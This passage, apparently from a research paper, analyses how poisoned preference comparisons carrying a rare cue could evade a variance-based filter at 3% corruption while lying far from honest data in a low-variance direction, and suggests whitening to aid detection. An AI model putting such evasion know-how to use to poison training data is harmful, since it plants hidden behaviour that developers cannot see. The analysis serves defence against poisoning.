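The theory gives some idea of what such a test might find. With 3% corruption, the filter's stopping threshold is a variance of 2.2σ². If honest comparisons have variance σ² in every direction, the poisoned ones trigger the filter only when they lie more than 6.5σ from the honest average in a shared direction. A cue that rarely appears in honest data separates the poisoned comparisons from the honest ones, but probably in a direction where honest comparisons vary little. If their standard deviation there is 0.1σ, the poisoned group could be more than 80 of those standard deviations away without triggering the filter. Whitening the data first, as Mandal and colleagues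 do, should make the group much easier to detect, provided the developer can estimate the honest covariance well enough for vectors with thousands of coordinates.
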